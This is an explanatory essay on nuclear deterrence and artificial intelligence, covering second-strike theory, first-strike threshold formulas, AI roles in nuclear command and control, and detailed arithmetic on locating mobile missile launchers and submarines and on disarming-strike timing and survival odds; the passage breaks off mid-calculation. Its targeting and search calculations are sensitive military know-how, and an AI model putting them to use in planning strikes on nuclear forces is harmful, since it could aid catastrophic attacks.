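# Nuclear deterrence and artificial intelligence

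## How nuclear deterrence works and where AI enters it

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. It developed in the 1940s and 1950s, as first the United States and then the Soviet Union became able to destroy the other's cities and neither found a defence that could reliably stop an attack. Nuclear-armed states have relied on fear of retaliation ever since. Artificial intelligence affects deterrence because retaliation depends on information about where the weapons are, whether an attack has begun, how a leader should respond, and whether the order gets through. Computers have long helped with parts of this work, and newer systems could make retaliation either more or less certain.

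### Striking back after an attack

The threat works only if enough weapons would survive the attack to carry it out. In the late 1950s many commentators took this for granted, reasoning that neither side would dare use the bomb because both had it. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, thought they were badly wrong. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," he wrote in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), and counting a side's peacetime weapons does not show whether that side could strike back. One journalist had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an opponent with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter estimated that even if the bombers were dispersed to ten sites in extremely strong shelters, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving.

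The owner of those bombers lacks second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command rather than its cities. A disarming strike is a counterforce attack meant to leave the opponent unable to retaliate.

Wohlstetter argued that surviving an attack is only one of six requirements for a retaliatory force. The force must also operate safely and affordably in peacetime, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy targets that shelters or evacuation may protect. Failing any one of these is enough to make the force ineffective, and an attacker has time to study the force and plan to exploit its weakest point. Meeting one requirement can also make another harder to meet. A submarine that hides well is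 likely to survive, but hiding also makes it hard to reach with an order.

Larger missile forces on both sides can be harder to disarm, so fewer weapons do not always mean more safety. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling worked through a simplified missile duel in which each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one missile on the other side, and the defender needs 100 survivors to deter. The attacker must fire a little over 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. These figures depend heavily on that even chance and on the attacker knowing where to aim.

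A state decides to retaliate and sends the order through its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, networks and procedures it uses to warn, order and restrain its nuclear forces. NC3 includes early-warning satellites and radars, and the analysts who assess their data. It also includes the links between a leader and advisers, the channels that carry an order to missile crews, bombers and submarines, and the safeguards that stop anyone from firing without one. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, cites an estimate that American NC3 has more than 250 separate systems on the ground, in space, under the sea and in the air, with varying levels of automation. An attacker who destroyed enough of a state's NC3 could prevent retaliation even if many of the state's missiles survived.

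A state that doubts its weapons or its command would survive an attack can instead plan to launch on warning, which means firing after it detects an attack but before the warheads arrive. This saves the weapons from destruction, but leaders must act on a warning that may be false. The risk is lower with bombers because they can turn back. Wohlstetter described the US Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure, under which bombers took off on a serious but ambiguous warning and turned back unless they received a specific order to go on. They would therefore return from a false alarm even if the radio failed. Nobody can dependably recall a missile, so leaders need clearer evidence before firing one, but launch on warning leaves them little time to wait for it.

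Wohlstetter also pointed out that alertness, dispersal and mobility each make a deliberate attack less attractive but add somewhat to the risk of an accidental one, an interaction he considered very unpleasant.

### Two senses of stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that war remains possible, but only if somebody deliberately chooses it. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, uses a stricter definition, which also requires that states have no incentive to race for more arms. The first definition is more useful here because a technology can set off an arms race without giving any state an immediate reason to attack.

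Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns whether a crisis itself creates pressure to strike first. Two states can remain at peace for years with their bombers parked on open airfields, because neither expects an attack. The bombers' vulnerability begins to matter once one state does expect an attack, so a long peace is rather poor evidence of crisis stability.

Schelling compared an unstable nuclear balance to a gunfight in the Old West, where either man could kill the other and whoever shot first had the advantage. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back with unimpaired aim, neither would gain by shooting first. Schelling therefore considered a balance stable when neither side could destroy the other's ability to strike back, and thought it hardly mattered whether their forces were equal. He concluded that a state should be content for its opponent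 to have submarines that the state cannot find, since an opponent with no fear of being disarmed has one less reason to attack. He thought navies had to search for submarines anyway, while hoping that no reliable way to find them existed.

### When striking first looks like the smaller loss

Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, turned this reasoning into a threshold in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He called it the "critical risk," the probability of being attacked at which leaders would be indifferent between waiting and striking.

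A simple version needs three quantities. Let p be the probability, as a state's leaders see it, that the opponent will attack if they wait. Let L1 be the state's loss if it strikes first, and L2 its loss if the opponent does. Peace costs nothing. Striking then costs L1 whatever the opponent had in mind. Waiting costs L2 with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is p × L2. Striking first is the smaller loss when

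p × L2 > L1, or equivalently p > L1/L2.

For example, suppose L1 is 80 and L2 is 100, because the opponent can retaliate almost as hard as it could attack. The threshold is then 0.8. Leaders who put the chance of attack at 0.3 expect to lose 30 by waiting and 80 by striking, so they wait. If better counterforce weapons cut L1 to 20, the threshold drops to 0.2. Leaders who still put the chance of attack at 0.3 now expect to lose 30 by waiting and only 20 by striking, even though the opponent's intentions have not changed.

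Schelling gave a more general formula that compares the losses from two mistakes, which explains why the threshold moves so far. Attacking an opponent who would not have attacked loses L1. Waiting for an opponent who does attack loses L2 − L1 more than pre-empting would have. In the first example these losses are 80 and 20, so leaders need odds of four to one that an attack is coming before they pre-empt. In the second they are 20 and 80, so odds of one to four are enough.

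At the other extreme, L1 equals L2 and the threshold is 1, so leaders would gain nothing by striking first even if they were certain of being attacked. Ellsberg treated secure retaliatory forces as approaching this condition. He suggested measures such as missile submarines and hardened missile sites, because they raise the opponent's L1 without adding much to the owner's ability to strike first.

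His example of a move in the wrong direction was a proposal to base American medium-range missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The Soviet Union could destroy these missiles in a surprise attack, so they would add little to Soviet L1. If the United States fired them first, they would do great damage, so Soviet L2 would rise sharply and American L1 would fall. The thresholds on both sides would then come down. An analysis that considered only whether more missiles would increase Soviet losses from attacking would have counted the proposal as a small improvement.

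### How one side's fear feeds the other's

So far p has been a fixed number, but in a crisis each side's p depends partly on how frightened the other side is. Schelling illustrates this with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

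Schelling found that such suspicions do not multiply between calculating players who know the odds. He gave each player some known chance of attacking irrationally or by accident. If that chance pushes one of them past the threshold for attacking, both attack at once. Otherwise, further layers of "he thinks I think" do not make an attack more likely. In his example, the threshold was 0.5. A chance of 0.2 on each side gave neither player reason to attack, but raising one side's chance to 0.8 led both to attack.

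Fear compounds when it changes the likelihood of an attack by degrees. Nerves can have this effect, since a frightened person is more likely to pull the trigger without deciding to. A fallible warning system has the same effect even on calm people. Leaders who grow more worried about a surprise attack will accept weaker evidence that one is under way, which makes them more likely to fire by mistake. The opponent sees a greater risk of being attacked and loosens its own criteria in turn. In Schelling's model, whether this process stabilizes or keeps escalating depends on how strongly each side responds to the other.

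In another invented example, a crisis on its own leads the leaders of two states to put the chance of being attacked at 0.12. Each side then adds to that 0.12 half of the other's latest estimate, to allow for the other's jumpiness. The estimates rise from 0.12 to 0.18 to 0.21 and level off near 0.24. If both states' thresholds for attacking are 0.2, both states pass them at the third estimate, although neither began with enough fear to attack. If the thresholds were 0.8, the same spiral would raise fear on both sides without leading either to attack.

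### What the ratio leaves out

Remaining at peace can also bring losses. Wohlstetter listed circumstances in which Soviet leaders might see great danger in not striking, including disastrous defeat in a smaller war and revolt spreading through the satellite states. If peace brings a loss of L0, the threshold becomes (L1 − L0)/(L2 − L0). With L1 at 80, L2 at 100 and L0 at 50, again invented figures, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.6. If L0 exceeds L1, leaders who follow the formula attack even when they don't expect to be attacked.

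Leaders also do not know these quantities. An L1 of 20 might average many outcomes in which almost nothing survives to retaliate with a few in which whole cities burn, and a leader may well refuse that gamble whatever the average. The ratio leaves out the moral weight of starting a nuclear war, unless L1 includes it. Nor does any one person make the calculation alone. Schelling thought that a government's decision in a crisis may depend on who is in the room and which studies happen to be finished, and Ellsberg allowed for impulsive behaviour and for subordinates who act without authority.

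The choice between all-out attack and waiting is also too narrow. Leaders can raise alert levels, negotiate, fight a limited war or put off the decision for another hour. Schelling argued that the danger of losing control can be useful, since a state that knows a crisis may get out of hand has a reason not to start one. If he was right, some of the danger in crises also makes them rarer, and a formula that starts once a crisis is under way leaves out this benefit.

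Zatsepina argues that states understand deterrence differently. She describes the Russian tradition as more coercive than the Western one, with room for deliberate ambiguity and early escalation, so a move one side intends as a warning may look to the other like preparation for an attack. Two governments could therefore agree on every number above and still misread each other's p.

Ellsberg called his framework at most "a machine for asking useful questions". It can be used to ask which of its quantities change with a new technology, for which side, and in which direction.

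### Four kinds of AI

Where AI enters nuclear deterrence depends on what one means by AI, and the debate often treats four different things as one. Horowitz separates older systems that follow if/then rules from machine learning, in which a system extracts patterns from data. Most current interest is in machine learning, but that term is still too broad.

Pattern-recognition systems classify sensor data. They might identify a missile launcher in a satellite image or a launch in infrared data. They typically return a label with a level of confidence, but they do not recommend what to do next.

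Game-playing and planning systems look for sequences of actions that reach a given goal. The best-known is DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat leading human players at the board game Go. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing very many games against itself, a method called self-play. A military counterpart might assign sensors to search areas or missiles to targets. Someone has to give it the goal and a description of how the world responds.

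Large language models learn from large amounts of text and answer questions or take actions by generating more text. They can summarise intelligence reports, draft options for a leader, or play the leader in a simulated crisis. Their flexibility makes them attractive, but it also makes their advice harder to check than a label on an image.

The fourth kind, strategic AI, is hypothetical. It would advise on or make choices about national strategy, with abilities far beyond those of any human staff. The Modern War Institute considers a version of this called artificial superintelligence. Such a system might expose submarines and mobile missiles, removing one of the supports of deterrence. But the institute expects that the side doing the hiding would benefit too, and that the contest between hiding and finding would speed up without ending.

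Evidence about one kind of AI is weak evidence about another. We can infer very little from a victory at Go about whether a classifier can find a submarine, and a language model's reckless behavior in a simulation is no reason to distrust a launch detector. A working military system may well combine several kinds of AI, so it makes sense to assess each component separately.

The table sets out where each could enter the chain from sensing to decision, and what it would chiefly affect.

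| Point in the chain | What AI could do there | Kind of AI | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching opposing forces | Search images and sonar data for launchers and submarines | Pattern recognition | The searcher's L1 and the target's L2 |
| Detecting an attack | Separate launches from harmless signals | Pattern recognition | Leaders' estimate of p, and the time they have |
| Assessing the situation | Summarise reports and suggest what the opponent intends | Language models | Leaders' estimate of p |
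| Preparing options | Generate and compare plans | Planning systems, language models | Leaders' estimates of L1 and L2 |
| Choosing | Recommend an action or, at the extreme, select it | Language models, hypothetical strategic AI | Who or what makes the judgement |
| Sending and carrying out orders | Reroute messages, steer uncrewed weapons, trigger retaliation | Rule-based automation, planning systems | The opponent's L1, and the risk of unintended launch |

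Most of the uses of AI in the table could either stabilize or destabilize deterrence. Horowitz suggests that faster detection might give a leader more time to think, while faster conventional warfare might frighten a government into adopting launch on warning or delegating launch authority in advance. Uncrewed nuclear-armed bombers or submarines could stay out longer and strengthen a small arsenal's second strike, but they would have no crew to notice if something went wrong. He expects the outcome to depend largely on how much states trust their second-strike capability, because those that doubt it have more reason to take risks with AI. That seems plausible and follows the logic of the threshold, but Horowitz says there is not yet the evidence to test such claims.

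According to Horowitz, many parts of the nuclear infrastructure have run automatically since the 1960s. A person had to activate the American system for transmitting launch orders, which then sent them to commanders in the field automatically. The Soviet Union had a computerised warning system, which produced a famous false alarm in 1983. It also had a partly automated system called Perimeter for passing on launch authority if the leadership stopped communicating. None of these systems used machine learning. Developers of a machine-learning launch detector would have to train it on simulated attacks, because there are no records of real nuclear missile attacks.

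## Finding mobile missiles and submarines

A missile silo cannot move, so it relies on concrete to protect the missile inside. Missile submarines and mobile launchers, which are vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles, are easy to destroy once found, so they survive by moving and hiding. A state that bases its second strike on either assumes that hiding will stay easier than searching. AI could undermine that assumption by interpreting sensor data faster than human analysts can. A state searching for these weapons could then expect to lose less by striking first, even if neither side had built a new weapon.

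### How a searcher would follow a launcher

The search for mobile missiles begins at their peacetime bases. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, describes North Korean missile bases as small sites, mostly in narrow dead-end valleys, with underground facilities for launchers, missiles and warheads. Radio Free Asia's *North Korean buildings near DMZ could be rocket infrastructure, experts say* (2026) counts at least 21 new drive-through buildings in satellite images of the area near the South Korean border, each about 52 metres long. Their number, design and location suggest that they are shelters for truck-mounted missiles or rockets. The images show roughly when the buildings went up, but not whether any of them holds a launcher today.

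Once a launcher leaves its base, satellites may photograph it on the road. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, describe a commercial fleet of 21 SkySat satellites that can photograph a given target about six times a day at a resolution of half a metre. Its owner, Planet, plans up to 30 visits a day at 0.3 metres. Planet also has more than 150 shoebox-sized satellites that photograph the whole Earth every day, but only at 4 metres. A vehicle 20 metres long would span about 40 pixels in a SkySat image and 5 in a daily image, so the daily images can show a new road but are rarely sharp enough to distinguish a launcher from a lorry. Frequent visits have become affordable because satellites have shrunk. The French SPOT satellites of 1986 to 1993 weighed 1,800 kilograms, cost $200 million to build and resolved 10 metres, while a SkySat weighs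 110 kilograms and costs less than $5 million.

Crews can avoid cameras by driving at night or under cloud. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that they can move in short bursts at those times. Radar satellites, however, work in the dark and through cloud because they send out microwaves and build an image from the echoes. Neither radar nor cameras can see into a tunnel, and Lalwani lists tunnels, bridges and netting among the hiding places.

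A drone can watch an area for longer than a satellite in low orbit, which passes over in minutes. Daryl Press, in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, points to long-endurance drones that circle outside an opponent's airspace and send back a stream of data instead of snapshots. He also describes unattended ground sensors that detect the vibration, noise or radiation of passing vehicles. But mountains block the view of a drone that stays outside the border, air defences can shoot at one that crosses it, and someone has to get the ground sensors into place.

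Launchers also rarely travel alone. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) explains that a moving launcher needs a guard force with its own vehicles, and that most countries keep the warhead crew separate from the launch crew as a safety measure. These groups have to communicate, and a searcher can intercept their messages or watch the convoy through drones, hacked security cameras and mobile phones. Crews that keep radio silence are harder to detect but, like hidden submarines, also harder to command.

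Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said on the same podcast that all this probably already produces more data than American analysts can digest. Machine learning can help. Developers can train a classifier on pictures of launchers, many of which governments parade in public, and run it on every new image. Other software can then combine the results with radar returns, intercepts and informants' reports.

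Combining sources means keeping a running estimate of where each launcher might be, and even an empty image changes the estimate. Suppose a launcher is equally likely to be in any of four valleys (the numbers here are invented). A satellite searches one valley with a sensor that would spot a launcher there 80% of the time, and finds nothing. The chance that the launcher is in that valley drops from 25% to about 6%, and the chance for each of the others rises to about 31%. An intercepted radio call might shift the odds again. A computer can repeat this for every launcher and stretch of road as new data arrive, far faster than a human staff could.

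### How fast the search area grows

A satellite observation of a mobile launcher becomes less useful as the launcher moves. If the launcher drives at 60 km/h in an unknown direction, after half an hour it could be anywhere within 30 km of where the satellite saw it, an area of about 2,800 square km. After ten minutes, the area is about 310 square km. The area grows with the square of the time, so cutting the delay to a third cuts the area to a ninth.

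This matters a great deal if the attacker plans to bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads, as most unclassified models assume, according to Winter-Levy. If one warhead could wreck any launcher within 3 km (another invented figure), covering the half-hour circle would take at least 100 warheads, and covering the ten-minute circle would take at least 11.

The same calculation can be applied to today's commercial satellites. Six visits a day leave an average gap of four hours, in which the launcher could travel 240 km. The circle would then cover about 181,000 square km, more than the whole of North Korea. Thirty visits a day would cut the gap to 48 minutes and the circle to about 7,200 square km. These circles overstate the area to be searched, because launchers mostly keep to roads and stop at borders. But the visits are unevenly spaced, so a crew that knows the satellites' orbits can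 drive during the longest gap and get farther than the average gap would allow.

Besides waiting for the next satellite, an attacker has to get the image to the ground, identify the vehicle, decide to strike, and wait for the weapon to arrive. AI can shorten the identification and perhaps the planning, but not the flight, which takes nearly 30 minutes for a land-based missile between the United States and Russia or China. The attacker also can't easily correct the missile's aim during the flight. Press notes that American nuclear weapons generally do not depend on outside signals for guidance, since an enemy might jam or manipulate the signals, and a receiver would give hackers a way in. A launcher that drives off as the missile takes off could therefore be almost anywhere within a half-hour's drive when the missile lands, even if the attacker tracked it perfectly until launch. Attackers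 can shrink that area by firing from closer, or by using aircraft and drones that are already overhead.

The hiding side can also enlarge the circle. Doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area, and Winter-Levy counts faster trucks among the cheap countermeasures. Lalwani adds that in a crisis, a state could attack the satellites themselves and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage. This would be provocative, so it is much more likely in a war than in peacetime. The searcher might also take it as a sign that something worse was coming.

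### A hundred launchers among a million trucks

Even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms, because missile launchers are rare. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and a million other trucks, and the classifier detects 99% of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other trucks. One sweep of the country would flag 99 launchers and 1,000 other trucks, so only about one flagged vehicle in eleven would be a launcher.

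If a stricter classifier cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01% but also cut the catch rate to 90%, a sweep would give 90 true detections and 100 false ones. That is a good trade for most purposes, but the classifier would now miss ten launchers instead of one. An attacker who fears retaliation may well prefer more false alarms to more missed launchers.

Checking each flagged vehicle with a different kind of sensor works better. Suppose a radar satellite with the same error rates examines all 1,099, and its mistakes are independent of the camera's. About 98 launchers and one ordinary truck would remain. This is the best case for combining sources. But both sensors might mistake a long trailer carrying a pipe under a tarpaulin for a launcher. If they both misidentified half of the 1,000 trucks, 500 false detections would remain.

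Decoys are built to exploit this weakness. A decoy needs the shape, weight and metal of a launcher but no missile, so it can be much cheaper than a real launcher. If the country in the example built 300 decoys that fooled both sensors nine times out of ten, the searcher would have 270 more false detections, nearly three times the number of real launchers, and a second look of the same kind would not remove them. Netting over roads increases the other kind of error by lowering the share of launchers that the classifier detects.

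All these sums assume that the sensors see every truck in the country, which is generous to the searcher.

### Lieber and Press's case, and the evidence since

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) makes the best-known argument that nuclear weapons are getting harder to hide. States protect these weapons by hardening them, concealing them or building many of them. Lieber and Press argue that missiles are now accurate enough to destroy hardened targets, that better sensors are making concealment harder, and that arms reductions since the Cold War have left fewer weapons to target. They calculate that a single warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. If they are right, a state whose mobile launchers become easy to find cannot rely on silos to protect its missiles instead.

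The article's argument about sensing starts with the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's summary of the article, lists what has changed since: better radar satellites, drones and autonomous ground sensors, equipment that persistently collects more kinds of signals, and faster processing and transmission of the results. According to the summary, finding mobile forces is getting easier but "remains a major challenge".

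They back it with a geographical analysis of how much of North Korea's road network sensors could cover. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, found this impressive but thought readers could come away with a somewhat exaggerated idea of how vulnerable mobile launchers are. According to a footnote in the article, the results do not apply directly to much larger countries such as China and Russia, which has roughly 140 times North Korea's area. Coverage also means only that a sensor could see a vehicle on the road. The launcher may not be on the road, and the classifier may not recognise it if it is.

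More recent evidence is mixed. Fetter and Sankaran report that China launched more than 400 satellites in about two years, as part of an effort to use satellites for military surveillance and targeting. They think that small satellites, machine learning and other new technologies could together make it possible to track mobile launchers persistently. American officers already have a similar worry about their own forces. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling, 2026) treats it as an open question whether US Army and Marine Corps missile launchers could survive against China. Those launchers are for use against ships and would operate near the enemy, so they would have a harder time surviving than a nuclear launcher deep inland.

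On the other side, 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a "Juche-Oriented" Nuclear Triad?* (2026) still describes North Korea's road-mobile launchers as "highly survivable once dispersed to the field". This is an expert judgement, not a test, but it comes nine years after Lieber and Press made their case and concerns the country where they thought it was strongest. The trend they describe seems real, but there is little public evidence that anyone can now find most of a country's dispersed launchers. Secrecy limits what either side can show, since a government that could find them would have good reason to hide it.

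### Why submarines are harder to find

Satellites can detect a truck on land using light or radio waves, but both fade quickly in seawater, so satellites can't detect a submarine at depth. Low-frequency sound travels a long way underwater, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening.

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to listen for the submarine's own noise. It doesn't give away the listener, but it works only if the submarine is loud enough. Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes no noise. Sound travels through seawater at about 1.5 km per second, so an echo that returns after 20 seconds comes from something about 15 km away. However, the pulse reveals the search to every submarine in the area, and the seabed and fish return echoes too.

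Sound also bends as temperature and pressure change with depth, so a submarine can be in a zone that little of the searcher's sound reaches. Winter-Levy points out that commercial shipping is making the oceans noisier and engineers are making submarines quieter. Nuclear-powered submarines are so hard to hear that they sometimes collide with each other.

Machine learning could pick a submarine's faint, regular hum out of the ocean's background noise better than a human listener. Horowitz mentions Task Force Ocean, a US Office of Naval Research project that sought to build datasets about the ocean and train systems to track better than people can. Algorithms could also help decide where to search. But software can only work with what the microphones pick up, and the cost of a search depends heavily on their range. A sensor that can detect a submarine 10 km away covers about 314 square km, so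 watching 10 million square km of ocean takes about 32,000 sensors, even with no overlap. If quieter submarines cut the range to 1 km, the same job takes about 3.2 million. These ranges are invented, but any tenfold cut in range multiplies the number of sensors needed by a hundred.

Submarines are much easier to find at chokepoints, because watching a line takes fewer sensors than watching an area. A strait 300 km wide can be watched by 15 sensors with a range of 10 km, or by 150 with a range of 1 km. During the Cold War, Soviet submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic, and they were louder than American ones. Lieber and Press write that for some periods the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was better at this than people commonly think, but says it never came close to a disarming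 strike. Both claims can be true, because the Soviet Union also had missiles on land.

Ludvik objects that this history shows how vulnerable submarines once were, and that secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing how vulnerable they are now. That seems right, but the Cold War record does refute the idea that submarines are inherently safe. If Soviet planners were as slow to adapt as Winter-Levy suggests, it also shows that a country may not find out in time that its submarines are vulnerable.

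Methods that don't use sound have other limits. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and a detector on an aircraft can pick this up. But the disturbance weakens with roughly the cube of the distance, so a detector a thousand times more sensitive would reach at most ten times as far. The same limit applies to quantum sensors, which may greatly improve such measurements. Press says that even sceptics expect fairly mature quantum sensing systems within about a decade. Radar satellites might also spot the faint wake a submarine leaves on the surface, though waves can hide it and a slow, deep submarine disturbs the surface less.

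Uncrewed underwater vehicles could carry sensors to where they are needed. Horowitz doubts that they will make the ocean transparent, because their limited size and power and the difficulty of communicating underwater would make real-time tracking hard. The power needed to push a vehicle through water rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so doubling the speed takes about eight times the power. A small battery-powered vehicle can drift and listen for a long time, but it cannot keep pace for long with a nuclear-powered submarine. To report a detection, it must either surface to use radio or send a slow acoustic message that others may overhear.

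Countries can also make their submarines harder to find. Winter-Levy mentions jamming, sabotaging sensors in contested waters, and playing a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. He cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who analyzed many of these measures and countermeasures and concluded that missile submarines will probably remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond.

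### From a detection to a track

A sensor at a chokepoint may detect a submarine passing at noon. At an illustrative speed of 10 km/h, the submarine could be anywhere within 10 km of the sensor by one o'clock and within 240 km by noon the next day. The larger radius covers 181,000 square km, the same area that the launcher could reach in four hours, and the submarine can also change depth. The searcher still knows that one more submarine is at sea, but will soon not know where to aim.

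Keeping a submarine's position current requires following it or tracking it from one sensor to the next without a gap. A following submarine has to stay close enough to hear its target and quiet enough to escape notice, possibly for weeks, while reporting from time to time. If the target hears it, the target's captain can change course, call for help or lead the follower away from other submarines.

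Missile trucks are easier to see than submarines, but they are also easier to confuse with one another. Suppose a launcher and two look-alike decoys drive into a tunnel and leave in different directions. Even a searcher who had tracked the launcher perfectly until then would have only a one-in-three chance of following the right vehicle. A second tunnel with two new decoys lowers that to one in nine. The searcher can recover only by finding a difference between the vehicles, such as their weight, heat or radio traffic.

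Horowitz also points out that knowing where a launcher is at one moment does not make a strike possible. The attacker would have to track many launchers at once across a large country and get their positions to the weapons before the launchers moved. A system that finds every launcher once a day could show the opponent's habits very well and still be nearly useless for a strike. For the same reason, a single detection, even of a very quiet submarine, is little evidence that the whole force is in danger.

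### Geist on AI as a tool for hiding

In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist challenges the assumption that more data and computing will eventually make everything visible, which underlies much of the worry about AI finding mobile missiles and submarines. Lin (2025) explains Geist's reasoning in detail in a review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer*.

Data used to find mobile missiles and submarines may be false, either because a sensor is faulty or because an opponent planted what it reports. The searcher therefore needs a theory about which reports to ignore. More data from the same sources can't supply that theory, because the new data might be false too. If the theory is wrong, adding data can make the searcher's estimates worse.

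Another part comes from computational complexity, the amount of time and memory a problem requires. Each new report must fit with all the others, and the number of ways to interpret them can grow much faster than the number of reports. Twenty detections that might each be a launcher or a decoy allow about a million combinations, and forty allow about a trillion. Good algorithms do not check every combination, but the hardest problems of this kind can still take more computing time than any realistic computer could provide.

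Lin notes two ways around this. The proofs concern the worst case, and typical cases may be manageable. An approximate answer may also be good enough and take far less computation. These qualifications weaken the complexity argument considerably, since finding launchers doesn't require a perfect picture of everything on the battlefield. But both shortcuts depend on assumptions about the problem, and an intelligent opponent can change the problem so that those assumptions fail. For example, if the software relies on launchers traveling in convoys, an opponent who learns this can send out convoys without launchers.

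That makes deception the strongest part of Geist's case. He imagines "fog-of-war machines", which Karadeniz (2025) describes in another review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, as systems that combine AI-generated deepfakes with false signals and radar deception. In Lin's account, the owner of the hidden weapons has a built-in advantage because it knows its own forces better than the searcher does. It can simulate an attack and test which countermeasures work, while the searcher has to plan without knowing what those countermeasures are. Physical decoys and false signals would probably matter more than deepfakes, because a government will trust its own satellites over a video.

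Press acknowledges that early algorithms were easy to fool, but argues that hiding will still get harder, because machine learning is good at finding subtle patterns in noise and will improve with more training data and faster processors. Secrecy also helps the searcher. The owner of the missiles or submarines can test decoys against a copy of a commercial classifier, but not against a military one it has never seen or a sensor it doesn't know exists. The side that knows more about the other probably benefits more, and which side that is may differ from one pair of countries to the next.

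Press adds that even sceptics concede that operators of nuclear forces will become less confident that their weapons can survive. This concession is important because deception can leave an attacker too unsure to strike while the owner, who doesn't know whether it has worked, may still be afraid. Geist himself argues that AI could have a huge effect on deterrence even if it never makes retaliatory forces vulnerable.

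### Different arsenals, different searches

The United States has no nuclear missiles on road-mobile launchers. Winter-Levy attributes this to public alarm at the idea of them driving through cities. An opponent searching for its hidden weapons would mostly look for submarines, which can reach the open Atlantic and Pacific directly from American coasts. Britain relies on submarines alone, and Horowitz notes that they have to pass through known chokepoints. He thinks that even there, deploying enough sensors would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI.

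Russia and China have mobile launchers and submarines, so a searcher would have to find both at the same time. The launchers can hide in very large territories. The submarines generally stay closer to home, so the area to search is smaller, but it is within reach of each country's own aircraft, ships and underwater sensors. Chinese submarines have to pass through chokepoints to reach the open ocean.

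North Korea is in a weaker position. 38 North expects most of the country's longer-range forces to stay on road-mobile launchers. North Korea began putting nuclear cruise missiles on ships in 2023 but has yet to deploy a ballistic-missile submarine, so it has little at sea to fall back on if it loses those launchers. Its small territory limits where they can hide, though mountains and many tunnels provide cover. The danger also depends on who is searching. According to War on the Rocks, a defence website, South Korea can watch North Korean sites intermittently, often using American data, but cannot watch them continuously on its own.

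Ludvik expects great powers to be able to keep their forces hidden if they are willing to pay for it, and smaller powers to struggle. He points out that this would be less of a change for the smaller powers, since it has always been doubtful that their arsenals could survive an attack. Stronger enemies have considered disarming them in several past crises but have never done it. He attributes this restraint mainly to the fear of conventional retaliation, and also to alliances, norms and geography, none of which depends on how well the weapons are hidden.

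## From finding weapons to a disarming first strike

An attacker that knew where every launcher and submarine was would still have to destroy them before any could fire. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things the attacker would have to do together: keep the opponent from launching on warning, destroy the opponent's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, stop any missiles that survive, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thinks the obstacle has always been the expense of doing this on the necessary scale, not any law of physics.

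### Hitting everything at once

Knowing most positions most of the time is not enough for a disarming first strike. Suppose an attacker knows the current position of each of 100 launchers 99% of the time, and loses track of each one independently of the others (this example and the others below are invented). At any given moment, it has only about a 37% chance of knowing all 100 positions. It could wait until it knew them all, but the positions would have to remain accurate until the weapons arrived.

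The weapons also take different times to arrive. A land-based missile takes nearly 30 minutes, but according to Pimpale, a submarine-launched missile on a low path can cover 2,000 km in 10. If the attacker fires both kinds together, the first warheads explode about 20 minutes before the last. If it times them to explode together, it must fire the slower missiles 20 minutes early, and the opponent's satellites may see them. Either way, the opponent has about 20 extra minutes to fire from its silos and move its launchers. Using only the fast missiles would avoid this, but the attacker's submarines would have to wait close to the opponent's coasts, and parts of western China are more than 2,000 km from any sea.

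After the first explosions, the attacker has to work out what it missed. Dust and smoke can block a satellite's view, and a wrecked decoy may look much like a wrecked launcher. If the assessment takes ten minutes and another missile takes ten more to arrive, a surviving crew has twenty minutes to fire or drive away. AI could shorten the assessment by comparing images from before and after the strike.

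### How many weapons would survive

Suppose the attacker destroys each of 100 launchers with probability 0.95, independently of the others. On average, five launchers survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. For an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a probability of about 0.993 per launcher. For a 99% chance, it needs about 0.9999, or one miss in 10,000.

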